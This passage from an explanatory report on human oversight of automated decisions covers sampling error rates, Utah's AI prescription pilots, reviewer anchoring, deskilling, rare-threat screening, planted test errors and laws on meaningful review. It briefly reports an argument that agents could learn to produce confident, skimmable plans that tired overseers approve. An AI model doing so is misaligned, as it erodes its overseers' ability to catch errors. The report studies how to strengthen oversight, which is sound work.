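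If the AI's true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 250 cases, that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. So if reviewers find no errors in 250 cases, the lender or regulator can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1.2%, but not that it is much lower. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same upper limit.

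The same formula gives the chance that a sample will miss a problem altogether. If 1% of decisions are wrong, 100 random checks will find no errors 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Cases checked, no errors found | Error rate could still be up to | Chance of missing a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 10% | 75% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Almost none |

Whether 1.2% is acceptable depends on volume and harm. At that rate, a service that issues 10,000 renewals a month would get up to 120 of them wrong. That might be tolerable for hay-fever tablets but not for blood thinners, and Doctronic's original list includes both. Reviewers would need about 3,000 error-free cases to show that the error rate is below 0.1%.

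The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise only 60%, then finding no errors in 250 cases is compatible with an error rate of about 2%, and reviewers who check 100 cases will find no errors 55% of the time when the true error rate is 1%.

This is why Utah's switch to counting each medication group separately was a large improvement. The drug list in the original agreement has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and mental health drugs. If 250 prescriptions were spread evenly over nine groups, each would have about 28, and finding no errors in 28 cases can't rule out an error rate of 10%. If the new groups match those classes, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the groups can advance.

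Even within a group, a rarely used drug that makes up 2% of renewals will come up only about five times in 250 renewals. For such drugs, it makes more sense to judge the risk directly and leave out the dangerous ones. Utah has removed two from Doctronic's list: butalbital, a headache drug, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

Agreement thresholds are looser than they look when there are few cases. If Nolla's reviewers agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 10%. The requirement to miss no hard stops is also a weak test if few patients should have triggered one. With only ten such patients, the system could catch all ten and still miss about a quarter of similar cases in the long run.

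A stricter threshold works better. An AI whose true agreement rate is 97% would have only about a 13% chance of getting over 98% on Legion's first 250 requests. But if the company could keep trying with the next 250, it would have about an even chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The rules should therefore specify what has to change before another attempt.

The size of the later sample should be based on the number of checks needed in each group, rather than a percentage of cases. If a service issues 300 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample is 30 checks. With a 1% error rate, those checks will find no errors about three times in four. At 10,000 prescriptions a month, 10% is 1,000 checks, which may be more than anyone needs to estimate the overall rate. A small service should therefore start with a fixed minimum number of checks.

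### Agreement with a reviewer who has seen the answer

All of these tests measure how often doctors agree with the AI, which is only a proxy for accuracy, and a poor one if the doctor sees the AI's recommendation first. In the pathology experiment described earlier, seeing a recommendation moved experts' estimates roughly halfway towards it.

The table below shows how often a reviewer agrees with each of the two models compared earlier, which were wrong 5% and 10% of the time. The middle column is for a reviewer who sees the AI's answer, accepts 80% of its wrong answers and overturns 1% of its right ones. The last column is for a reviewer who judges alone and is wrong 4% of the time, as before.

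| AI's true error rate | Agreement if the reviewer sees the answer | Agreement if the reviewer judges alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 91% |
| 10% | 97% | 87% |

Doubling the AI's error rate lowers agreement by one point when the reviewer sees the AI's answer, but by nearly five when the reviewer judges without seeing it. Both versions of the AI would meet a 95% agreement threshold if the reviewer saw the answer, but neither would if the reviewer judged independently, partly because the reviewer makes mistakes too. A threshold therefore means little unless the rules also specify what the reviewer sees.

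According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement between clinicians is a sensible benchmark, since no AI can agree with every doctor when doctors disagree among themselves. The comparison would be more convincing if the doctors had reached their views separately. Doctors may also disagree with each other mostly about trivial matters while the AI's mistakes are dangerous, so it helps that the state has asked for each disagreement to be rated by risk. Early cases ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk".

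Hiding the recommendation doesn't make a reviewer fully independent either. Doctronic's doctors used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney problem and the AI doesn't ask, the doctor will probably approve the renewal too, and the record will show that they agreed.

Only another source of information can expose that kind of error. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the patient's existing health record. The slides for the board list improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot. It would be cheaper for a doctor to phone 50 randomly chosen patients and take their histories again. At the lender, an auditor could ask a few applicants for their original payslips instead of rereading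 the figures the software extracted.

### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. In a letter dated 20 April, it complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. Its main medical objection was that every refill is a clinical decision that requires somebody to consider the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep refilling without that assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

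The state replied the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials pointed out that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the AI had to ask about the matters the board listed. Patients must also see a clinician at regular intervals. The state could change or cancel the pilot at any time, so officials declined to suspend it.

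This addresses the fear that patients were already getting unreviewed prescriptions. It is a weaker answer to the objection to the plan as a whole, because the state is using full review to find out whether it can stop reviewing every prescription.

Doctronic describes most renewals as routine and based on guidelines, which would make them suitable for decision preparation and eventually for supervised operation, but the board thinks each one needs a domain expert. The pilot's results suggest that both are partly right. Of every 1,000 requests, the AI appropriately escalated 193, and the first doctor wanted more information on another 65, so about a quarter needed more than routine handling. The case for automation depends on whether the AI can recognise these requests, and it missed up to 65 of the 258.

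The state has since given the board more influence. The state and the board now have a joint working group, and Nolla met with the board before getting approval for its pilot. A physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised a different worry in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). TechTarget reports that she warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor may be able to change an AI system substantially after an organisation has accepted it, without the scrutiny it faced at the start. She also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone.

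Doctronic's founders have already described changes of this kind. One told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more cases after the results on overcautious escalations. The other hopes to add injectable drugs, such as some for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. Neither plan is unreasonable, and the state is not rushing to reduce overcaution. But the AI now escalates the cases it classifies as doubtful, so its record on easier cases is poor evidence of how it would handle the doubtful ones.

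Utah does have a formal barrier to widening the scope. Its agreements cover one product and a defined set of tasks, and the office must approve any amendment to Doctronic's plan in writing. The company therefore can't add drugs by itself, but an amended plan may not get as much outside scrutiny as the original, which was Mello's point.

### How experienced users supervise coding agents

Utah's companies need a regulator's permission to reduce review, but people who use coding agents can do it by changing a setting. Anthropic has measured how these users behave. In Claude Code, a user can approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command, or let the agent proceed without asking.

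In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn here is the work the agent does in response to one message.)

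The two trends are consistent. People who approve every action have little need to interrupt because they can reject a bad action before it happens, whereas people who let the agent run have to watch it and step in. Experienced users seem to have moved from decision preparation to supervised operation without giving up control, and they have probably also learned to recognise when the agent is going wrong.

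The figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many mistakes they missed. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave up after ten, so experience may not be the whole cause. Letting an agent act first is also much safer in programming, where people can usually restore yesterday's version of a file, than with prescriptions or loan refusals. In those cases, the organization shouldn't leave each reviewer to switch to checking samples as their confidence grows.

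Other workplaces could usefully measure both how often staff approve cases by hand and how often they intervene. If the lender's staff approve fewer cases by hand but intervene more, they are probably still supervising. If both numbers fall, staff may have stopped paying attention, or the software may have improved. Checking whether staff catch planted errors would help to show which.

### When to go back to full review

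The evidence that justified sampling applies to a particular system doing a particular job. When either changes, some of that evidence no longer counts.

| Event | Why the old evidence is weaker | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Reviewers tested a different version | Test it on past cases, then review live cases in full for a time |
| New population | The earlier sample contained few people like these | Review every case in the new group |
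| Policy change | Reviewers judged past cases by the old rule | Review every case the new rule affects |
| Serious incident | The sample failed to reveal a dangerous fault | Pause automatic decisions or review them all until someone finds the cause |

In Utah's newer pilots, a company must report a critical failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Once it does, automatic prescribing is paused immediately and a doctor must again review every case.

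Updates are harder to handle because they can be frequent. If the lender went back to reviewing 250 cases after every small change, it might never leave full review. It could instead run the new version on 2,000 past applications and read only those where the answer changes. If that happens in 3% of them, a reviewer has 60 files to read. This works less well for Doctronic, whose AI also interviews the patient. A new version might ask different questions, and the old transcripts wouldn't contain the answers. Tuning the system to escalate less should also count as an update, even if the underlying model stays the same.

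A system can start receiving cases from a new population even if its owner changes nothing. If a rival stops lending to freelancers, many of them will apply to this lender instead. The lender can detect the change with the drift measures described earlier, then return only freelancers' applications to full review.

Tightening review should require less evidence than loosening it, because a few weeks of unnecessary checking usually do less harm than weeks of undetected errors. Suppose the lender believes its error rate is 0.3% and checks 100 random decisions a month. If that rate is right, a month's sample would contain two or more errors only about 4% of the time, or roughly once every two years, so the lender could return to full review whenever that happens.

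Going back to full review takes spare staff, as stopping a model does. If a service like Doctronic's handled 10,000 requests a month with a 10% sample, doctors would look at about 3,520 of them. At three minutes each, that is 176 hours. Full review would take 500 hours. The company would have to find the extra doctors at a day's notice, and some of them may be out of practice at judging routine cases. If it can't find them, it should accept fewer requests until it can.

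## Keeping people able to do each role

Doctors who return to full review after months of sampling may have lost some of the skill they need for it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants where machines ran the process and people took over when something failed. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions. Someone who has only watched for months may overshoot, and then can't tell whether the plant or their own correction is at fault. They also need more skill than usual, because they take over when something has gone wrong.

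This problem affects each role at the lender differently. Underwriters lose practice if the model makes their routine judgments, reviewers become less attentive and careful when almost every proposal is right, and the model owner loses touch with individual cases. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, whereas someone who steps in only for emergencies has to act before getting that feel.

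Experiments support part of this account. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) cites work by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand were better at noticing its failures than people who monitored an automatic one. It is less certain whether experts also lose skill by working with AI, and the best evidence comes from colonoscopy.

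### Colonoscopy with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a tool in late 2021 and, as part of a trial, switched it on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

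Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 examinations without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). With AI, the rate was 25.3%. Comparing only the later examinations, with and without AI, would have suggested that the tool was helping, although detection with it was no higher than before it was introduced.

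The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because the researchers didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference. But the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors may have been busier, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The detection rate also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which could happen if those rates were high partly by chance.

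Doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience seem unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have become used to waiting for the AI's marks, even on days when there were none. That would be a lapse of attention, which should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial tested what happens when the AI is taken away completely. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

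| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Their own trial could have missed a modest lasting change, because three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase and the trial didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres. In Poland, doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the adenomas they missed may have been mostly small.

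In an October 2026 review, Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling by medical AI only in the Polish study. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* drew a more reassuring conclusion from research by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection didn't decline after AI arrived. But that research covered three years, so doctors could also have improved for other reasons.

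The evidence is too mixed to justify keeping AI away from experts, but it is a good reason to measure how they perform without it. Suppose each of the lender's seven underwriters decides ten old applications a month with the model's output hidden, and the lender knows the right answers. If their usual unaided error rate is 12%, detecting a rise to 16% across the group takes about 560 files, or eight months. The lender couldn't say much about any one underwriter from those results.

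### Where the next underwriters learn

Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually. The next generation of operators wouldn't have those skills, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute because people forget most of what they never use.

The same could happen at the lender. Its underwriters now get only the 80 hardest applications a day. New underwriters used to learn from ordinary files what a healthy small business looks like, which helped them recognise an unhealthy one. Now the lender has no routine underwriting to give beginners and little reason to pay for them. It may hope to hire people that other lenders have trained, but those lenders may also be planning to hire trained underwriters rather than train their own.

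AI doesn't necessarily make training worse. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among six endoscopists, those who had trained with AI had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies. The sample is small, but the result fits the Norwegian one. In both studies the learners still examined every patient themselves while the AI pointed things out. A junior underwriter whose files go straight to the software gets no practice, and is closer to the consultants who let AI do their whole task and learned nothing from it.

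The lender could train people on old applications. A trainee would decide each application without seeing the model's output, then learn whether the borrower repaid. At eight minutes each, 2,000 applications would take about 267 hours. If that time costs $60 an hour, the lender would spend $16,000 per trainee, which it would recover if the training prevented eight wrong decisions that would have cost $2,000 each.

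Old files don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, and trainees can learn only about past problems from them. Bainbridge made a similar point about simulators, which can't include faults nobody has thought of, and recommended teaching general strategies instead of specific responses. So trainees also need to work on live cases beside an experienced underwriter, who can explain what made them suspicious.

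### Rare threats in airport baggage

People miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. Policy reviewers face this problem, which psychologists have studied closely in airport security. Screeners look for weapons in X-ray images of bags, and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that well under 1% of bags contain a threat. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when researchers cut the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained staff, including radiologists and airport officers, are susceptible too.

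*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains part of what goes wrong. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests they want stronger evidence before flagging a bag.

Some of this is sensible. If *p* is the share of bags with a threat, a screener who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible should flag a bag when the evidence is stronger than:

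(1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it is to appear in a bag with a threat than in a harmless one. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for flagging a bag is 1 when half of all bags contain a threat and 99 when 1% do. But if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold at 1% is only about 0.1, so the screener should flag even bags that are probably harmless.

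For the lender's reviewers, the threshold is about 12 if 2% of proposals are wrong, a missed error costs $2,000 and a wrong override costs $500. Reviewers may demand much stronger evidence than that, because they notice the trouble caused by overturning a correct proposal, while the lender or the applicant bears the cost of a missed error.

Giving people more time may not be enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms.

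Many airports similarly use software that projects stored images of weapons onto the X-rays of some real bags, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Screeners see apparent threats more often, and airports can identify those who miss too many. Many countries require this software. But some of the images look unrealistic, so screeners could learn to recognise the fakes without getting better at finding weapons. Screeners also need regular computer-based training to keep up their performance, according to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*.

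Planted cases aren't always better than a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

### Planted errors, rotation and volume limits

Four of the lender's reviewers share 220 cases a day, or 55 each. If 2% of the software's proposals are wrong, each reviewer sees about one error a day. Planting three more errors a day among each reviewer's cases raises the share of wrong proposals to about 7% and takes 18 minutes of the reviewer's time. After 20 working days, the lender has 60 tests per reviewer, enough to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within about 12 percentage points.

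The benefit of the planted test cases depends on how often they lead reviewers to override correct proposals. If the tests raise the share of errors that reviewers catch from 20% to 40%, the lender gains $8 per case. The tests cost about $0.44 per real case. If wrong overrides also rise from 1% to 2% of correct proposals, that costs another $4.90, leaving a net gain of about $2.70 per case. If wrong overrides rise to 3%, the lender loses money.

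Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. The lender can reduce this risk by telling reviewers that the tests exist and revealing each one as soon as they have decided it, so that they learn from the mistake without blaming the software. The lender must also ensure that a planted refusal never reaches a real applicant.

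**Rotation** moves people to a different task before they get tired or careless. A reviewer might spend the morning on prepared cases and part of the afternoon deciding a few from the original documents, without the software's summary. This also keeps them practiced at finding evidence. Switching to another queue of prepared cases would help much less, since the work is the same.

A **volume limit** fixes how many cases a person may decide in a day. On the earlier figures, the limit would be 60 for each of the lender's four reviewers, or 240 in total. The late freelance earnings would push the queue to 250. Ten cases would then wait or go to someone else, and the model owner would learn about a backlog that would stay hidden if everyone worked slightly faster to clear it.

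The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cites applies to people watching a display where very little happens. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic attention experiments use signals that disappear, whereas a screening image stays until the reader moves on. This evidence therefore doesn't require the lender to give reviewers a break every 30 minutes, but the lender shouldn't pay anyone to watch a dashboard all day, because an automatic alarm can do that better.

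### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

People who check logs may have plenty of time and still find the job hard to do well. The tutors described earlier had to comment on at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. Faas and colleagues assessed the tutors' work using five characteristics from research on job design:

- **Stimulating:** the work is varied and has a purpose.
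- **Mastery:** people understand the AI and their own role, and find out how well they are doing.
- **Autonomous:** people can choose how and when to do the work.
- **Relational:** the work connects them with colleagues and with those it affects.
- **Tolerable:** the workload is manageable and doesn't put them in conflict with the AI's role.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* applied this list to oversight after workshops in which people had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer, which left less than 15 seconds for each, and they found this frustrating and ineffective.

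The tutors had enough freedom and could manage the workload, but they struggled with repetition, uncertainty and a lack of contact with students. One called the work time-consuming "for the wrong reasons", because helping students was the part of tutoring that mattered to them. In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations | Tutors could focus on interesting ones, though the work was still repetitive |
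| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Tutors felt more of a sense of community |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | These helped, but tutors wanted them more often |
| Saving a conversation for later | Tutors had little need for it, but one used it to get advice from colleagues |
| Messages to students | Some tutors could respond more directly, but students couldn't reply |
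| One update to the assistant based on tutors' comments | Tutors could see some effect, but wanted continuous improvement |

Ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors. Seven also rated the work as no more relational than before, or less so. Sharing conversations may have made them notice how little contact they had with students. The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, so these results are suggestive at best.

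The interface couldn't remove the tutors' doubts about their impact because their corrections had little effect for it to show. Somebody has to use the corrections to change the assistant before the interface can show tutors what changed. The tutors also had no agreed standard. One noticed that they had criticised a behaviour in one conversation and its opposite in another. Software can help find such conflicts, but someone with authority has to decide how the assistant should behave.

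The lender's auditors could end up in the same position. The model owner could answer each correction within two weeks, saying what changed or why nothing did. If two auditors disagree about a rule, whoever maintains the policy should settle it.

### Model owners who never see a case

The model owner's charts may not show a fault that the system is compensating for. Bainbridge described how automatic controls can counteract a failure so well that nobody notices it until the controls can no longer compensate. Suppose the lender's software asks for a payslip whenever its income data look incomplete. If the data get worse, approvals may stay at 700 a day while payslip requests rise from 50 to 200. Approvals will fall only when applicants get tired of the requests and leave, so the owner would see the problem earlier by tracking the number of requests.

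Knowing the work well helps the owner think of such measures. The owner could decide five applications a week from the original documents, which would take two and a half hours at half an hour each. Five files are too few to reveal a small change in the error rate, but the owner might learn from them how freelancers get paid and why their data arrive late. The evidence for this practice comes mostly from research on machine operators, so it is weaker than the evidence on rare errors.

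Owners also need practice at stopping the system. Once a quarter, staff could handle 50 live applications with the model switched off. At eight minutes each, that takes under seven hours and shows whether people still know what to do. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control a plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator instead. She concluded that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least experience of intervening.

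### Agents that wear out their users

AI agents can put all these strains on one person. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing agents degrades the abilities that oversight requires. Someone using an agent has to work towards their own goal while approving its actions, checking its results and anticipating harm. After many approval requests, they stop reading each one closely. They also get less practice at the work because the agent does it.

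Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident plan that is easy to skim, so if developers treat approval as a sign of success, they may train agents to produce more such plans.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to share responsibility for preventing this. Developers can ask users to record their own view first, group related actions into one review, and limit what an agent may do without permission. Employers can schedule breaks and regular work without AI, and drop targets that reward quick approval. They can also plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them, or check whether review times are falling while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. A lender that wants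 honest reviewers should probably use the results to arrange training and rest before punishing anyone.

The paper considers the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It responds that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions. It also argues that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up.

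The colonoscopy evidence supports the objection more than they allow, since the Norwegian doctors showed no lasting loss of skill. But those doctors still did every examination. Someone who hands an agent the whole task, as many users now do, is more likely to lose skill. The proposed training loop is also plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential problem and don't measure it.

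### Skills that people can give up

Some skills can be lost without causing a problem. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter responding to the Polish study and sharing its title, call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who spends less effort scanning for polyps may have more attention for exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do next. They compare this to using calculators and autopilot. In their view, reallocation becomes unsafe when hospitals don't preserve the abilities people need if the AI is missing, impaired or misleading. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off.

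How much the loss of unaided skill matters depends partly on how often the AI is available. Suppose AI raises adenoma detection to 33% when it is on, but unaided detection falls from 28.4% to 22.4%, as it did in Poland. Patients as a group are then better off only if the AI is on for more than about 57% of examinations. A hospital that has it every day could accept the loss more easily than one that shares a single machine between four rooms.

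That calculation leaves out the skill of noticing when the AI is wrong, which people need most while it is running. In the trials where doctors received faulty advice, the AI was available throughout, and the danger came from having it available.

A skill is safer to give up if something else can check the machine. The lender's underwriters can forget how to calculate monthly repayments by hand, because a second program can confirm the figure. A second program can't confirm in the same way whether a business will survive a change of owner. If nobody at the lender can still judge that without the model, nobody there can tell when its answer is wrong, or teach a new underwriter to do so.

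## What the law asks of each role

A lender can choose which skills its staff may give up, but some laws require a person to keep making a judgement even if software could make it more accurately. None of these laws uses the terms domain expert, policy reviewer or system owner, but their wording usually implies one role more than the others, so the table sorts them by that role.

| Law or guidance | Role it mainly concerns | Status in December 2026 |
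|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120 | Domain expert | In force since January 2025 |
| Medicare's WISeR model | Domain expert | Began in six states in January 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Policy reviewer | Has applied since 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Policy reviewer | Rules on automated decisions in force since February 2026 |
| US guidance on banks' models | System owner | New version since April 2026, not enforceable |
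| US guidance on changes to medical AI | System owner | Final, not binding |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | All three | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Refusals that only a clinician can make

SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, regulates how health insurers in California decide whether treatment is medically necessary. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024, according to The Almanac's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* (2024).

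The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may make those decisions. They must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

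The bulk sign-off that former Cigna employees described would break this rule, because a doctor can't consider a medical history without opening it. Unlike the industry's voluntary commitment, the rule also covers claims that insurers review after treatment. When an insurer writes to a doctor to refuse care, it must give the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible. Someone who signed thousands of refusals would therefore get many calls, but the manager who set the pace might not get any.

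The law still allows software to help prepare decisions. Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised* notes that the law does not entirely prohibit AI. Software can gather the records and match them to the coverage criteria, and apparently it can also propose a refusal. It must not "supplant" clinicians' decisions, but the law doesn't define how much influence would count as supplanting them.

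It is also unclear whether software can approve care alone. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which could include approvals, but that sentence refers to a subdivision that covers only refusals and changes. It seems more likely to me that only those need a clinician.

The US government has a similar rule for WISeR, a trial in Original Medicare, the government health insurance mainly for older people. In the trial, private companies use AI to help decide whether selected services qualify for payment. It runs from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2031, according to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. HCC Buddy's *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims* reports an effort in Congress to repeal WISeR.

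CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* requires an appropriately licensed clinician to review every refusal. These clinicians are experts by training, but part of their task resembles a policy reviewer's. In Medicare's existing prior authorisation, contractors compare each request with written coverage rules (congress.wiki, *Record*, 2026). A licence requirement therefore determines who may refuse a request, but not whether the AI should support that person's judgement or prepare the decision for them.

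The companies also have a financial interest in the result. According to a question-and-answer sheet published by Warren County, New Jersey, they receive a percentage of the savings from their reviews, and CMS penalises them for inappropriate refusals. Suppose a company earns 10% of the saving, or $400, for refusing a $4,000 procedure. If CMS detects one wrong refusal in ten and takes back the fee, it must also charge a penalty of more than $3,600 for each one it detects to make wrong refusals unprofitable on average. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a company from the trial for inaccurate decisions.

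### What counts as meaningful involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right has exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents.

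The article applies only to decisions made solely by software, so an organisation could try to avoid it by adding a person who approves everything. EU data-protection regulators anticipated this in guidelines that Ben Green (2021) quotes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Under these guidelines, the person's involvement must be more than a "token gesture", so they need the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant information.

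The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* says the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply retroactively. For law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The general rules use the same test.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026, and Hogan Lovells (2026) expected the final version that summer. Under the test for employers described in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*,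 a person must be actively and genuinely involved, able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and authorised to change the outcome.

| Rule | Authority | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, with regulators' guidelines | Can change the decision | All the relevant information | No minimum |
| UK Act, as explained to employers | Can change the outcome | Enough for active and genuine involvement | Before the decision takes effect, with no minimum |
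| SB 1120 | Only a clinician can refuse | The doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and circumstances | At most five business days, or 72 hours if urgent, with no minimum |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a meaningful review, but a regulator could calculate how long reviewers have for each case and ask how they managed to read the file in that time. The lender's four reviewers have a combined 24 hours a day for 220 cases, or about six and a half minutes per case. If two of them leave, the other two will have just over three minutes per case.

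The reviewer has to act before the decision takes effect, so if a lender moves from reviewing every refusal beforehand to checking a sample afterwards, most of its refusals become solely automated. In the UK, it must then tell applicants about the decision and let them comment, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. In the EU, it also needs one of the exceptions. These rules probably cover automatic approvals too, since a loan contract has legal effects.

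When the review is poor, the lender may still believe that its reviewers take it outside the rules, and so give applicants neither the safeguards nor a real review. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* summarises the regulator's work with more than 30 employers, which found that employers often rely solely on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

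### Guidance for owners of bank models and medical AI

The 2026 US bank guidance replaced both the 2011 document known as SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Banks can also ignore the new guidance more easily. regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC, one of the three supervisors, as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". A large bank can still use the guidance to decide who monitors a model and how closely, but it can't assume that a competitor does the same.

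If the lender were a large bank, the guidance would cover its scoring model but not a language model that prepares files for its reviewers, because the guidance excludes generative AI. The supervisors were planning to request information about generative AI and agents, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (July 2026). Until they issue more guidance, the owner of the language model has less official guidance than the owner of the scoring model.

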